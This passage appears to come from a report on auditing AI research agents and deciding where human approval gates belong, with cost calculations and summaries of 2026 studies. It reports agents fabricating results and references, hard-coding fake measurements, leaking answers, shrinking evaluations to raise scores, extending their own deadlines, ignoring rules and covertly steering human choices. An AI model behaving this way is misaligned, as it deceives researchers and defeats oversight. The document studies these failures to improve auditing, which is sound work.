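An auditor who receives the toy paper without having watched the 30 runs can judge it in four ways. Each method in the table takes more work than the one above it but leaves less to take on trust.

| Method | What the auditor needs | What it can expose in the toy experiment | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the paper | The paper | A wrong average, an overconfident sentence about the third dataset | Extra training for one arm, if the paper does not mention it |
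| Read the paper with its files | Code, settings and logs | The extra training, a misspelled switch, leaked test images | Outputs that someone edited after the runs |
| Recompute the results | The stored predictions and the true labels | A miscopied accuracy, a faulty average over batches | Predictions that come from faulty code |
| Rerun the experiment | Data, seeds, software versions and a machine | Invented or edited outputs | Any mistake that the code repeats |

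The less demanding methods are still needed after a rerun, because a script that trains one arm for longer will produce the same misleading gain again.

### Reading only the paper

Some errors are visible in the text. Suppose the toy paper concludes that mirroring has no effect on the third dataset because the measured difference is −0.1 points. If the five seed-by-seed differences have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the 95% confidence interval is −0.1 ± 2.776 × 1.2/√5, or about −1.6 to 1.4 points. This range includes both zero and the 1.3-point gain measured on the second dataset, so the results are compatible with either no effect or a useful one.

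Agents often treat a non-significant result as proof that no effect exists. *A Society of AI Scientists*, a study led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall and published in November 2026, let 936 agents from 35 laboratories do research for twelve weeks. People supplied topics, hardware and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The agents wrote 936 studies and reviewed each other's work. Maier (2026) reports in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* that 68% of the 552 abstracts with null results made this mistake.

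Flaws in the code are much harder to judge from the text. One of the laboratories founded a journal whose AI referees read only the manuscripts. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. The journal's editor, also an AI agent, concluded that such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one".

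An objection was therefore 1.1 times as likely for a broken draft as for a corrected one (11/16 against 10/16). If half of all submissions are broken, an objection raises the probability that a particular one is broken from 50% to only 52% (11/21), and the lack of an objection lowers it to only 45% (5/11). With so few drafts, the true ratio could be as high as about 1.8, but even then an objection would raise the probability to only 64%. The ratio was about 2.6 for the model that Luo and colleagues gave logs and code as well as the paper.

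The same weakness affects a more flattering result from the study. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that the agents produced more rigorous research than humans. On a ten-point scale for experimental rigor, the agents' papers scored about two points higher than 202 matched human preprints. But according to Maier, two Gemini models gave these scores after reading only the text. A detailed methods section can therefore earn a high score for rigor even if the code does something else. Maier also reports that the agents' overall advantage came entirely from one laboratory with a structured replication procedure.

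Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, compared judgments of the same papers with and without the files. Their test, ResearchArena, gave three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code, running on models from early 2026) 13 computer science topics and three attempts at each. With only short guidelines, the agents chose the ideas, ran the experiments and wrote 117 papers, at a cost of about $9 each.

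An automated reviewer that saw only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10. It gave an average of 5.59 to papers that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted in 2025, and 5.34 to papers that ICLR rejected. The reviewer hardly distinguished good papers from bad ones, so its scores are weak evidence that Claude Code's papers were roughly of conference standard. Its averages for accepted and rejected papers differed by 0.25 points, compared with 1.52 points for human reviewers of the same papers. It also recommended accepting 52% of the papers that ICLR had rejected.

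### Reading the paper together with its files

Zhang and colleagues then had all three agents review every paper with read-only access to its code, logs and results. They instructed the agents to compare every number in the tables with the results file, confirm that the logs showed real training, and check that the code implemented the method described. Finally, two of the researchers inspected each paper together with its files and all the earlier reviews. They focused on whether the paper matched the files, because that is easier to settle than whether an idea is new.

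| Measure | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score from the paper alone | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Average score with the files | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Papers that did not match their files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Papers with false references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Papers with underpowered experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Papers with a mismatch between plan and execution | 18% | 21% | 33% |

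The drop in scores is weak evidence that the files caused it, because the reviewers changed too. The 117 papers averaged 2.9 from Codex, 3.9 from Claude Code and 5.7 from Kimi Code. If Kimi Code had been the only reviewer, every agent's papers would have scored higher with the files than without them. Judges also disagreed about the papers in *Into the Unknown*, so an audit report should name the model that made each judgment.

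The human inspection is stronger evidence because anyone with the files can repeat the comparison. The inspectors found three kinds of failure. Zhang and colleagues call the mismatches between papers and files "fabricated results", but the category also includes wrong settings and missing components, which may be careless mistakes. Claude Code, for example, reported results for 87 benchmark programs when the files supported only 20. In a paper on image recognition, Kimi Code wrote typical benchmark results into the code and produced its "measurements" by drawing random values around them.

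An *underpowered* experiment is too small to support its conclusion, for instance because it uses one small dataset or a single seed. A *plan/execution mismatch* means the agent left out something it planned, such as a baseline. Codex had the fewest mismatches between papers and files, but often because it ran narrow pilot studies. An accurate report of one seed on one dataset would match the files but provide little evidence about mirroring.

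Kimi Code planned the most experiments, about 13 per paper, but took only four hours for the whole process, whereas Claude Code planned about 11 and took 13 hours. An auditor can quickly check whether the recorded time is long enough for the number of experiments. If each run in the toy experiment takes 20 minutes and the machine handles one at a time, 30 runs need ten hours, so logs that cover only two hours cannot be complete.

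None of the 117 papers reached the standard of a top conference. Newer models have replaced the three that the agents used, so the rates are probably out of date. But mismatches between paper and code were still the most common integrity failure among the newer agents in *Into the Unknown*.

Reading the code can expose serious problems quickly. When the agents' journal ran out of credit for its referees, the editor instead read the code of three waiting submissions and, according to Maier, found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. One program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. One prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover. One script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

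The editor warned the other agents. Within two minutes, one of them checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into the experiment, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

### Recomputing the results from saved outputs

An auditor who has the stored predictions can calculate the results without relying on the agent's analysis code. For the toy experiment, a short script would compare each run's 2,500 predictions with the true labels, calculate 30 accuracies and average the differences.

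The agents in *A Society of AI Scientists* kept unusually good records for auditing, with a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to output files. Some agents recomputed headline findings from these files and reproduced every claim they tested. This is good evidence that the numbers matched the outputs, but the outputs may not have measured what the paper described.

At one point, agents plotted thousands of rate-limit errors as a "collapse" of self-improvement. An online service with a rate limit returns an error message instead of an answer when it receives too many requests. Recomputing the plot from the same data would have produced the same collapse, so an auditor would have had to read the individual responses to see that most of the apparent failures were error messages.

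A similar problem could affect the toy experiment. If a full disk left 400 of a run's 2,500 predictions blank, a script that counted blanks as wrong answers would lower the measured accuracy by up to 16 points. The auditor's script should count blanks and error messages separately from wrong answers.

Saved outputs can also be used to test a referee's criticism. Suppose a referee objects that most of the toy experiment's gain comes from the first dataset. Leaving that dataset out lowers the average gain from 1.2 to 0.6 points, so the objection is justified.

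A guest editor at the agents' journal turned each of 276 criticisms into a script and ran it on the data submitted with the study it criticized. The scripts overturned the study's headline conclusion for 77 of the 156 major criticisms (49%) and 24 of the 120 minor ones (20%). One study can receive several criticisms, so these figures do not show how many studies were wrong. But a referee's opinion of how serious a problem is can't replace the calculation, since many major criticisms left the conclusion unchanged and some minor ones overturned it.

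### Rerunning the study with a different model

A second agent can do much of an audit, but it may have the same blind spots as the agent that did the research. Maier reports this problem among the 936 agents, many of which used the same families of models. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, summarizes a similar experience from a protein-design competition, where a separate reviewing agent helped but shared assumptions with the agents it checked.

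In five studies described in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026), an OpenAI model chose the question, did the research and wrote the paper, and a model from another developer, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, reviewed it. The studies used public environmental data, such as satellite images and weather forecasts, and all the local computation ran on one laptop.

The research agent had to save its plans before the experiments that used them, log every claim with its evidence, and provide a single command that regenerated all the reported numbers, tables and figures. The reviewer received a copy of the draft and these records. It wrote down the result it expected based on the title and question, then ran the command without access to any AI service. It also checked that the plans were older than the results, looked for earlier work on the question, and listed its findings.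 The review took 20 to 73 minutes per study. The research agent then had two hours to revise the paper.

The reviewer reproduced the reported numbers in all five drafts but asked for major revisions to four, mainly because of how the agent had interpreted its results. One study asked whether numerical summaries of satellite images help to find wetlands with similar water conditions. As a control, the agent had scrambled the summaries so that they no longer matched the places they described. The scrambled summaries changed the result as much as the real ones did.

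Before seeing the results, the agent had written a rule for qualifying its claim in this situation, but the abstract did not follow the rule and presented the improvement as real. After the review, the agent wrote that the satellite summaries had not been shown to help. In another study, the abstract opened with the largest of four estimates and omitted planned tests that had given different results. Rerunning the code could not have revealed either problem, because every number was correct.

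The research agent fully or partly adopted all 40 of the reviewer's findings, but nobody reviewed the final versions. Fujimura did not compare the reviewer with one from the research agent's own model family, so the studies do not show how much it helped to use a different developer's model. The research agent also wrote the command that the reviewer ran, so a mistake in the command could affect both the original result and the check. An auditor therefore has to read the command before relying on the check.

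Fujimura also had two other models review the final papers without the files. They gave the work 4.3 and 2.8 out of 5 for ease of verification, while the reviewer that had the files gave it 5. The models and the versions of the papers differed, so the gap can't be attributed to the files alone.

### Which records exist, and what missing ones mean

Most audits cannot include a rerun, because 83% of the 24 research systems that Ding and colleagues examined released code but only 38% released seeds, execution traces or both. Seventeen systems (71%) released their prompts, and 16 (67%) disclosed their method for choosing which results to report. Ding and colleagues did not test whether the released code still runs, so the share of systems whose results an outsider could reproduce may be lower than 38%.

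Seeds and traces help an auditor establish whether a run happened as described. The number of attempts and the selection rule show whether a result is the best of many. A list of human interventions shows how much of the work the system did alone, and the source of a baseline helps the auditor judge whether the comparison was fair.

Missing records do not show that a claim is false. Wang and colleagues label each claim supported, contradicted or unverifiable. In their audit of four research systems, a limited search left 198 checks unresolved. They then had GPT-6 Astra search more widely. It found support in 135 cases (68%) and a contradiction in 35 (18%), and 28 remained unresolved. Human reviewers checked 20 selected verdicts and changed six, all in the claim's favor, mostly because they found missing run records. An auditor should therefore ask for a missing file before concluding anything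 from its absence.

Having the harness collect the records is safer than asking the agent for them, as the many incomplete submissions in *Into the Unknown* suggest. Agents can also make mistakes in the records they keep. In three of Fujimura's studies, the research agent lost track of which messages it had already answered and extended its own deadline by up to 260 seconds. Fujimura could correct the times because a separate agent had logged them.

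### An audit package for the toy experiment

The package below is enough for all four kinds of audit. Its largest new item, the set of 75,000 predictions, would take up less than a megabyte as plain text.

| Item | Contents |
|---|---|
| Plan | The plan specification, saved outside the agent's control before the first run |
| Run list | Every run that the harness started, including crashed and unplanned ones |
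| Code and settings | The exact code for each run, 30 configuration files and the software versions |
| Data | The version of each dataset and the lists of training and test images |
| Raw outputs | 30 logs with times and error messages, and 2,500 predictions per run |
| Commands | One that rebuilds the results table and one that repeats any single run |
| Claims | Each conclusion, the results behind it, every departure from the plan and every human intervention |

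It makes sense to start with cheap checks that could make the expensive ones pointless:

1. **Write down the main claims.** For "Mirroring improves accuracy by 1.2 points on average", the auditor needs 30 accuracies and evidence that the two arms differed only in mirroring.
2. **Compare the run list with the plan.** It should show seeds 1 to 5 in both arms of each dataset, and the auditor needs an explanation for any extra runs before going on.
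3. **Recompute the results.** The auditor's own script should reproduce the 30 accuracies and the average gain. In a longer paper, the claim-to-evidence checker can help to trace the remaining numbers.
4. **Read the code that could favor one arm.** This includes the data split, the mirroring function, the accuracy calculation, the error handling and anything that differs between the arms. The logs should show 5,000 updates of equal batch size in every run.
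5. **Repeat some of the runs.** The auditor should choose them at random after receiving the package, so that the agent cannot prepare only those runs.
6. **Run new tests.** Shuffling the labels or switching mirroring off can expose errors that an exact repetition would reproduce. Seeds 6 to 10 show whether the gain persists in runs that the agent could not have selected.
7. **Return to the wording of the claims.** The auditor marks each one as supported, contradicted or unverifiable.

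A few reruns are likely to detect widespread invention but can easily miss a handful of altered results, so the number of runs to repeat depends on what the auditor suspects. If the agent invented the outputs of 15 of the 30 runs, four random reruns would have a 95% chance of including at least one invented run (1 − (15 × 14 × 13 × 12)/(30 × 29 × 28 × 27)). If it invented only three, the chance would be 36%, and the auditor would need 19 reruns to reach 95%.

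Even an honestly reported result may not repeat exactly on a different machine. Before comparing results, the auditor should run one configuration twice with the same seed to see how much the accuracy varies. If the two accuracies differ by 0.1 points, a similar difference from the agent's reported value is no cause for suspicion, but a difference of three points needs an explanation.

Claims in the same paper can receive different verdicts. If the package has everything except the run list, the auditor can confirm that the 30 reported runs give an average gain of 1.2 points, but can't verify that the agent did no other runs. The agent's own result of −0.1 points on the third dataset would contradict the sentence "Mirroring improves accuracy on all three datasets."

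## Deciding where a person must check

An audit finds errors after the agent has spent the time and money. An approval gate can stop an error earlier, but the agent has to wait and a person has to pay attention. Someone who must approve every step will soon read very little of what they approve, so approval should be required only where the errors it could prevent justify the delay and the reviewer's attention.

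### When a gate pays for itself

A gate pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the work contains an error at that point, *d* is the share of such errors that the person catches and gets corrected, *L* is the loss if an error goes uncorrected, and *c* is the time or money spent on the check. *L* and *c* must be in the same unit, such as hours of a researcher's time.

Suppose the agent in the toy experiment has a script that runs, and the researcher could read it before the agent starts the 30 runs. Suppose also that *p* is 0.375, the share of running scripts that were wrong in the earlier calculation about retries, and that *d* is 0.6. If a wrong script would cause 8 hours of rework, the check saves 0.375 × 0.6 × 8 = 1.8 hours on average, so it is worth spending an hour on. If the script only draws an exploratory plot that takes half an hour to redo, the check saves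 about 7 minutes on average, and the researcher should let the agent carry on. With these values, a one-hour check breaks even when a wrong script would cause about 4.4 hours of rework.

A second gate saves less time than the first. If the researcher catches 60% of the wrong scripts and the agent corrects them, *p* falls to 0.15. An identical second check would then save 0.72 hours but take an hour. In practice it would probably save even less, because the researcher has already missed the remaining errors once.

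An automated check, such as a script that compares two configuration files, takes seconds, so it is worth running even if it saves only 7 minutes. The researcher's hour is better spent looking for errors that a script is unlikely to detect, such as the use of a dataset of handwritten letters in a study of mirrored photographs.

The rule compares averages, so it suits mistakes that a researcher can undo and that recur often enough to average out. Before a robot uses up an irreplaceable sample, a gate may be sensible even if its average saving is smaller than its cost. The rule also needs values of *p* and *d*, which hardly anyone has measured. Rough guesses are good enough when one side is ten times the other, but not when the two are close. The cost should include time spent on false alarms, which can be considerable if the reviewer often objects to sound work.

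### Comparisons with and without people

The best test of a human check would run the same agent on the same tasks many times, with and without the check. Early comparisons fall well short of that. *Agent Laboratory* (2025) describes a research system with two modes. In autonomous mode, a person supplies the idea and the agents do the rest. In co-pilot mode, a person reviews the work after each subtask and either lets the agents continue or gives them notes and has them repeat it.

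Ten doctoral students rated the autonomous papers at 3.8 out of 10 overall, compared with about 5.9 for papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. An automated reviewer gave the same papers 6.1, so it would have been a poor substitute for a human check. The co-pilot papers scored higher overall than the autonomous ones, but they averaged only 2.4 out of 5 for experiment quality, compared with 3.2 for autonomous papers from the same model. Different people rated the two sets, and the researchers had chosen the topics of half the co-pilot papers themselves, so the comparison doesn't show how much of either difference came from supervision. The models also date from 2024.

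*PaperClaw* (2026) has a similar problem. One judge gave 7.0 to both an autonomous paper and a paper with human guidance, but the two were on different topics. Another autonomous draft, which had stalled after a feasibility check and had no measured results, scored 3.0. The developers conclude that human guidance mainly helps the weakest runs, which is plausible, but three papers are very little evidence for it.

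A more useful comparison comes from *AutoResearchClaw* (2026), which tested one system on the same ten machine-learning topics with seven schedules of human input. The system divides its work into 23 stages. A paper counted as accepted if it scored at least 5 out of 10. The published acceptance rates leave out runs that produced no valid paper, so the table below converts the rates to counts of accepted papers out of all ten topics.

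| Schedule | Stages with human input | Valid papers | Accepted papers, out of 10 topics | Average score of valid papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No human input | 0 | 8 | 2 | 4.03 |
| Literature, experimental design and final review | 3 | 10 | 5 | 5.03 |
| Before the experiment only | 3 | 8 | 3 | 4.28 |
| After the experiment only | 3 | 6 | 3 | 5.08 |
| Six selected stages, before and after | 6 | 8 | 7 | 7.27 |
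| Boundaries between phases | 8 | 7 | 3 | 4.86 |
| Every stage | 23 | 10 | 5 | 5.19 |

The six selected stages were literature screening, the hypothesis, the experimental design, the analysis of results, the draft and the final review. Early input made designs feasible, for example by cutting one experiment from 240 combinations of settings to 60. Late input kept the claims consistent with the measurements but could not help when the experiment produced nothing usable.

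The developers also conclude that approving every stage adds noise. The evidence for this is weaker, because the difference between seven accepted papers and five could easily be due to chance. The average scores differ more, but most of the extra interventions were approvals without comment, which seem unlikely to make a paper worse. Even the gap between seven accepted papers and two would arise by chance about 7% of the time if human input made no difference and the runs were independent.

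The human input was also scripted, with the system receiving prepared expert advice at fixed stages. The experiment therefore shows how much good advice helps, but it did not test whether a busy researcher would notice the problems, so it gives no estimate of the rule's *d*.

One of the ten topics shows the effect of such advice. The system had to compare methods of cross-validation, which estimate a model's accuracy by repeatedly holding out part of the data. Without human input, it reported exactly zero bias for all eight methods. An automated check warned that the conditions were identical, but the run continued, and the paper passed the check on its numbers because the zeros were real logged values. The paper scored 4.0 without human input and 8.0 when the system was advised to verify that the methods gave different results. Making the automated warning stop the run until a person had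 looked at it might have fixed the problem with less human effort.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of a person. An agent built benchmarks for other AI agents and revised them over ten rounds. A benchmark counted as good if it passed five quality checks and the other agents scored low on it. The main test agent scored 90 on a benchmark that the building agent had chosen and built alone. On a benchmark about replies to peer reviews, the test agent scored 84.4 when the building agent had a one-sentence brief, and 43.5 when it had a detailed specification and selected source material.

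In a second test, the agent was building a benchmark of silent bugs in training code and had stopped making progress after five rounds. Li and colleagues then split the run in two. One copy continued alone, and the other received three instructions from a person, one of which was to use complete source files instead of excerpts. The final scores were 88.1 without the instructions and 64.2 with them, where a lower score means a harder benchmark. Another model, which had played no part in the revisions, scored 83.8 and 48.8, an even larger gap, so the added difficulty was not specific to one model.

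Both copies had the same agent, task, source material and history, so differences in model or task cannot explain the gap. Chance could, because each copy ran only once. The person also supplied new ideas rather than only approving or rejecting the agent's work. None of these studies compares live reviewers with no reviewers over many runs of the same task, so the value of an ordinary approval gate remains unmeasured.

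### Good execution and poor judgment

Studies of agents working alone provide more evidence about where a required human check might help. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes six-day experiments in which agents worked on the questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 of credit for the language model, plus additional computing time. The original authors gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6.

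The agents ran hundreds of experiments and fixed almost every technical problem, including repeated crashes on rented machines. People intervened three times, to patch a bug in the harness, grant an extra day and ask for a more readable text. None of these interventions changed the direction of the research.

The agents went wrong in choosing a direction. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other was trying to detect when a model meets data unlike its training data. It rejected six approaches within 14 hours based on small tests, then spent most of the remaining 110 hours on a paper arguing that no such method would work. Both agents finished with more than half their model credit unspent.

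AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections as the human experts, and the agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but did not redesign the experiments. A review does not work as a gate if an agent can answer it with a caveat, even when the reviewer is right. For the same reason, *d* in the rule should count only the errors a reviewer mentions that someone then corrects.

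The team repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness and saw most of the same failures. This makes it less likely that one model or harness caused them, but the team did not test a version in which a person corrected the agent's course. A check at hour 14 could have affected 110 hours of the agent's work, so that looks like a good point to require one. It is unknown whether a short conversation then would have saved the paper.

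*NeuriCo*, another research system, showed a similar pattern on a larger scale. Its developers ran its agents 180 times on more than 60 machine-learning ideas over 20 weeks. The agents were good at summarizing literature, selecting data and honestly reporting results that showed no effect, but the developers found that the agents "cannot judge research quality". This study also had no comparison group of runs with human guidance.

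Even routine execution can need human attention. *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems* (2026), a study of agents that improved a search system for telecom support tickets, found that operational problems often required human "babysitting". The study compared the agents with human-led research, but the agents started from a dataset, code and baselines that people had prepared. The comparison therefore does not show what the agents could have done alone.

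*The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes Sakana AI's newest research system. A development version helped produce a paper on training neural networks without the standard algorithm, and ALIFE 2026, an artificial life conference, accepted the paper after "limited human edits and verification". It was the team's only submission, so the acceptance was not selected from many attempts. But nobody submitted an unedited version, so here too it is impossible to tell how much the human work contributed.

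### The case for fewer gates

Agents that work quickly can lose a lot of time waiting for people. Pistillo and colleagues quote a report on employment at Anthropic, published by the company in October 2026, which found that Claude sessions were idle about 80% of the time, waiting for human input. Without these waits, a session could finish up to five times as fast. The gain for the research as a whole would be smaller, since one person can run several sessions and work on one while the others wait.

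People also can't check everything because there is too much of it. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Because the monitors flag only one or two transcripts in every thousand, Pistillo and colleagues calculate that people read between one in a million and one in two million of all transcripts. They infer from OpenAI's own report that between 1 and 10 of every 100,000 internal coding sessions there reach a human reviewer. Anthropic would need more than 20,000 full-time reviewers to spend just one minute on each of 50 million weekly transcripts.

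These figures describe safety monitoring, and Anthropic's include only its most-used internal platform. Researchers also read agents' results as part of their ordinary work, so the figures do not show what share of experiments nobody checks.

Newer models may also make fewer mistakes. If *p* fell from 0.375 to 0.05 in the hypothetical example, the expected saving would drop from 1.8 hours to about 14 minutes, and the one-hour check would no longer be worth doing. But people tend to give more reliable agents longer tasks, which raises *L*. If an undetected error could waste 80 hours instead of 8, the expected saving would be 2.4 hours and the check would be worth doing again.

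People can also be wrong about where agents fail. In the six-day experiments, the agents resolved nearly all of their errors, although nine of eleven experts had expected them to get stuck on errors. A team with the same expectation would have had people check the debugging but not the choice of hypothesis.

Automated reviewers can do some of the checking. In the benchmark study, an AI judge found answers in files that the tested agents could read, and noticed that a saved "book chapter" was a university homepage. In the Agentic Scientist, an experiment must pass automated checks before the search starts: one agent reviews the experimental design, the harness runs short tests, and a judge checks that the final evaluation uses different data from the search. The last check addresses a fault that Luo and colleagues found in older systems, where test results could influence the choice of experiment.

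### The case against

When people check the work at fewer points, they have seen less of it by each check and may approve it without understanding it. Pistillo and colleagues quote a warning from Anthropic that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand". They also cite a 2026 Anthropic trial by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in which AI agents had secret instructions to favor a particular option in research decisions. People chose that option 86% of the time. Judging the agents' influence would require knowing how often people choose it without such an agent.

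A person who approves code without understanding it has a low *d* in the rule. If the researcher in the first example catches only 10% of wrong scripts, the expected saving falls from 1.8 hours to 0.3 hours. The gate may even do harm, because colleagues who see the approval will probably check less carefully.

AutoResearchClaw pauses for review when its estimated uncertainty exceeds a threshold, which it adjusts according to how often the researcher overrules it at each stage. This saves time if the researcher checks results carefully. If the researcher approves them without reading, the threshold will still rise and the system will stop pausing for review.

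Like AI auditors, AI reviewers at a gate can share the agent's blind spots, which limits how many errors they catch. Two reviewers who each catch 60% of errors would together catch 84% if their misses were independent, but only 60% if they missed the same errors.

A team can measure *d* by planting errors. US airport security does this by projecting images of weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays, and Pistillo and colleagues propose similar tests for people who review AI agents. Companies have tested their automated monitors this way but have published no comparable test of their human reviewers. In the toy experiment, a colleague could slip ten faulty scripts into the researcher's normal reviews. If the researcher caught six, the best estimate of *d* would be 0.6, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.26 to 0.88. *d* may also be lower in daily work, because people tend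 to be more careful when they suspect a test.

### Working rules for long sessions

*The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026) describes a practical compromise for mathematics and machine learning. The researcher supplies the question, the data and tools, and any earlier work. The agent asks about anything unclear and writes a plan, which the researcher must approve. The agent then works alone for hours or days, while the researcher occasionally reads its report and changes the priorities if necessary. Finally, the researcher checks the results thoroughly and decides what is worth publishing.

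Between these checks, the agent follows ten rules, each written in response to a failure the team had seen. One forbids changing the evaluation, because an agent had reduced the number of test samples to save time, which improved its score. Another requires the agent to treat a crash as a bug. An agent had run out of memory and concluded that its method did not scale, when the cause was one unnecessarily large matrix. A third allows only one change per experiment, so the agent can tell which change made the difference.

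Other rules reduce the work of checking. The agent has to finish everything that needs no human input before it reports, so it doesn't stop every hour to ask whether to continue. It tests each program in three steps, first for seconds to see whether it runs, then for minutes on a small sample, and only then in full. It may use the small tests to find bugs but not to draw conclusions. Drawing conclusions from such tests was the mistake in the six-day experiments. The agent also labels every claim as verified, partially verified or unverified, so the researcher knows where to start reading.

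In the longest session, which lasted over 20 hours, the agent ran more than 40 experiments on an optimizer, the part of a training program that updates the model. It reduced a standard measure of prediction error by about 5%. Because it had tested its changes separately, it could attribute about 3 points of the reduction to one change and 2 to another. Zimmer and colleagues caution that the result comes from one type of model and one dataset, and that they cannot guarantee the method is new.

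The team did not compare sessions with and without the rules, so the evidence for the rules is the team's own experience. The rules are also mostly written instructions, which agents can forget. In the six-day experiments, the agents at first acknowledged explicit rules about exploration time but later ignored them. The harness should therefore enforce any rule the result depends on.

The same approach would give the toy experiment three human gates. All the values in this table are hypothetical.

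| Possible gate | *p* | *d* | *L* | Expected saving | Cost of the check | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan specification, before the first run | 0.30 | 0.6 | 12 hours | 2.2 hours | 30 minutes | Yes |
| Start of each run | 0.01 | 0.2 | 30 minutes | 4 seconds | 2 minutes | No |
| Repair that changes a file path | 0.02 | 0.6 | 8 hours | 6 minutes | 10 minutes | No |
| Repair that changes a training setting | 0.40 | 0.8 | 8 hours | 2.6 hours | 15 minutes | Yes |
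| Final claims, checked against the audit package | 0.25 | 0.6 | 40 hours | 6 hours | 3 hours | Yes |

Having a person check every repair would waste time, but checking none would let the dangerous ones through. The harness can distinguish many dangerous repairs from harmless ones by comparing the code and settings before and after each repair. It continues the runs if the agent corrects a file path, but pauses and shows the researcher the changed line if the agent halves the batch size after a memory error.
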